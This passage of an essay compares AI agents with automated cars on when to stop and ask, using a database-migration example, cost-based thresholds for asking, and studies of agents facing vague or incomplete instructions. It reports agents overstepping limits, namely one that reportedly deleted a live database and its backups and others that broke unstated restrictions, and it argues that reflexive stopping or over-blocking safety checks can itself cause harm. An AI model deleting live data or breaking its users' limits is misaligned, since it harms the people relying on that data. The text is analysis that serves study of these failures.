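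$$50(t+5) < 510 \quad\text{so}\quad t < 5.2$$

These figures are invented and leave out the downside of trying again another night, but they show why a rule such as "stop when unsure" can be dangerous. Even a human who replies within half an hour, which is quick for an office, would be far too slow for this task.

An outside safety check can create the same problem. When auto mode has blocked Claude Code too many times, the agent stops and asks the user, or the process ends if no user is present. That is a sensible precaution for most tasks, but in this example it could leave the records split between two servers without anyone knowing. The checker might even block an attempt to reverse the move, since that involves deleting records from the new server, and a mass deletion looks dangerous out of context.

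A better plan reorders the steps so that the agent copies all the records while the website still uses the old server. The agent then checks that the copies match, carries over any changes customers have made in the meantime, and switches the website to the new server. It deletes the old records a week later. If it halts at any point before the switch, customers notice nothing. After the switch, new orders exist only on the new server, so going back gets harder as they accumulate. The agent should therefore ask any questions just before the switch.

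Undoing a mistake also requires a copy that the agent can't destroy. Ji and colleagues recount a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which provided software that car-rental businesses relied on. An agent was reportedly working on a task in a test environment when it deleted the live database and its backups.

Kröger and Brettin suggested keeping automated cars off roads where a fallback would leave no acceptable option. The equivalent for agents is to wait until somebody is available to answer before starting a step they can neither finish nor undo on their own.

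### Where the comparison breaks down

Many digital actions are much easier to pause, copy or reverse than a car's movements. An agent can rehearse a database migration on a full copy of the data and delete the copy if something goes wrong. Waymo (2026) uses simulation to test rare events before its cars encounter them, but a simulated street only approximates a real one.

If undoing a bad edit to a draft is twice as much trouble as answering a question, Chow's threshold for asking is a 50% chance of error, and the agent should usually make its best guess. If deleting the wrong live data is 10,000 times as bad as having to answer a question, the threshold is 0.01%. A robotaxi's threshold also varies, but rarely this much. So agents need to stop and ask less often than cars about most of their actions and more often about a few. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested hardly made that distinction.

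Unlike cars, agents can also state an assumption and let someone correct it later. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examines agents that research a topic and write a report. It sorts their responses to vague requests into those that ask a question, those that state an assumption and continue, and those that show no sign of noticing the problem. Stating an assumption works well for a report because the reader can reject it before acting on the report. A car entering a junction can't rely on other drivers to correct its assumption afterwards.

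General models also know far more than a driving system. A model that has read about thousands of database formats is less likely to meet one that is completely unfamiliar, so rare objects may matter less. But an agent can't learn from its training data which of three old branches a particular user wants to delete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but still struggles to work out what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, but it fits the test results. More training examples can help a car recognise a flooded road, but they often can't supply an instruction the user left out, so the agent has to ask.

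The lessons about human capacity and shared failures need less adjustment for AI agents, because they apply wherever many copies of a system rely on a few human helpers. A queue of agents waiting for help does less harm than a queue of stopped cars because their work is easier to undo, but only if each agent stops where it is safe to wait.

The lesson about averages probably matters more for agents than for cars, because agents have no single agreed task and no operational design domain. Everyone knows roughly what a taxi should do, and traffic law applies whether or not the passenger mentions it, but an agent's limits may be known only to its user. When Huang and colleagues left the restrictions out of their instructions, the agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but broke at least one unstated restriction in every task they completed. It is somewhat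 unfair to blame an agent for breaking a rule that nobody gave it, although a careful employee would have guessed some of those rules or asked.

Deciding what to count is also hard without an agreed task. California can define a stoppage event because a car that stands in a lane for two minutes and needs help is easy to recognise. During a two-minute pause in its work, an AI agent might have failed, be waiting for the answer to a sensible question or be running a long calculation. Regulators would have to define such events separately for different kinds of work, starting with those where a halt or a wrong guess does the most harm.
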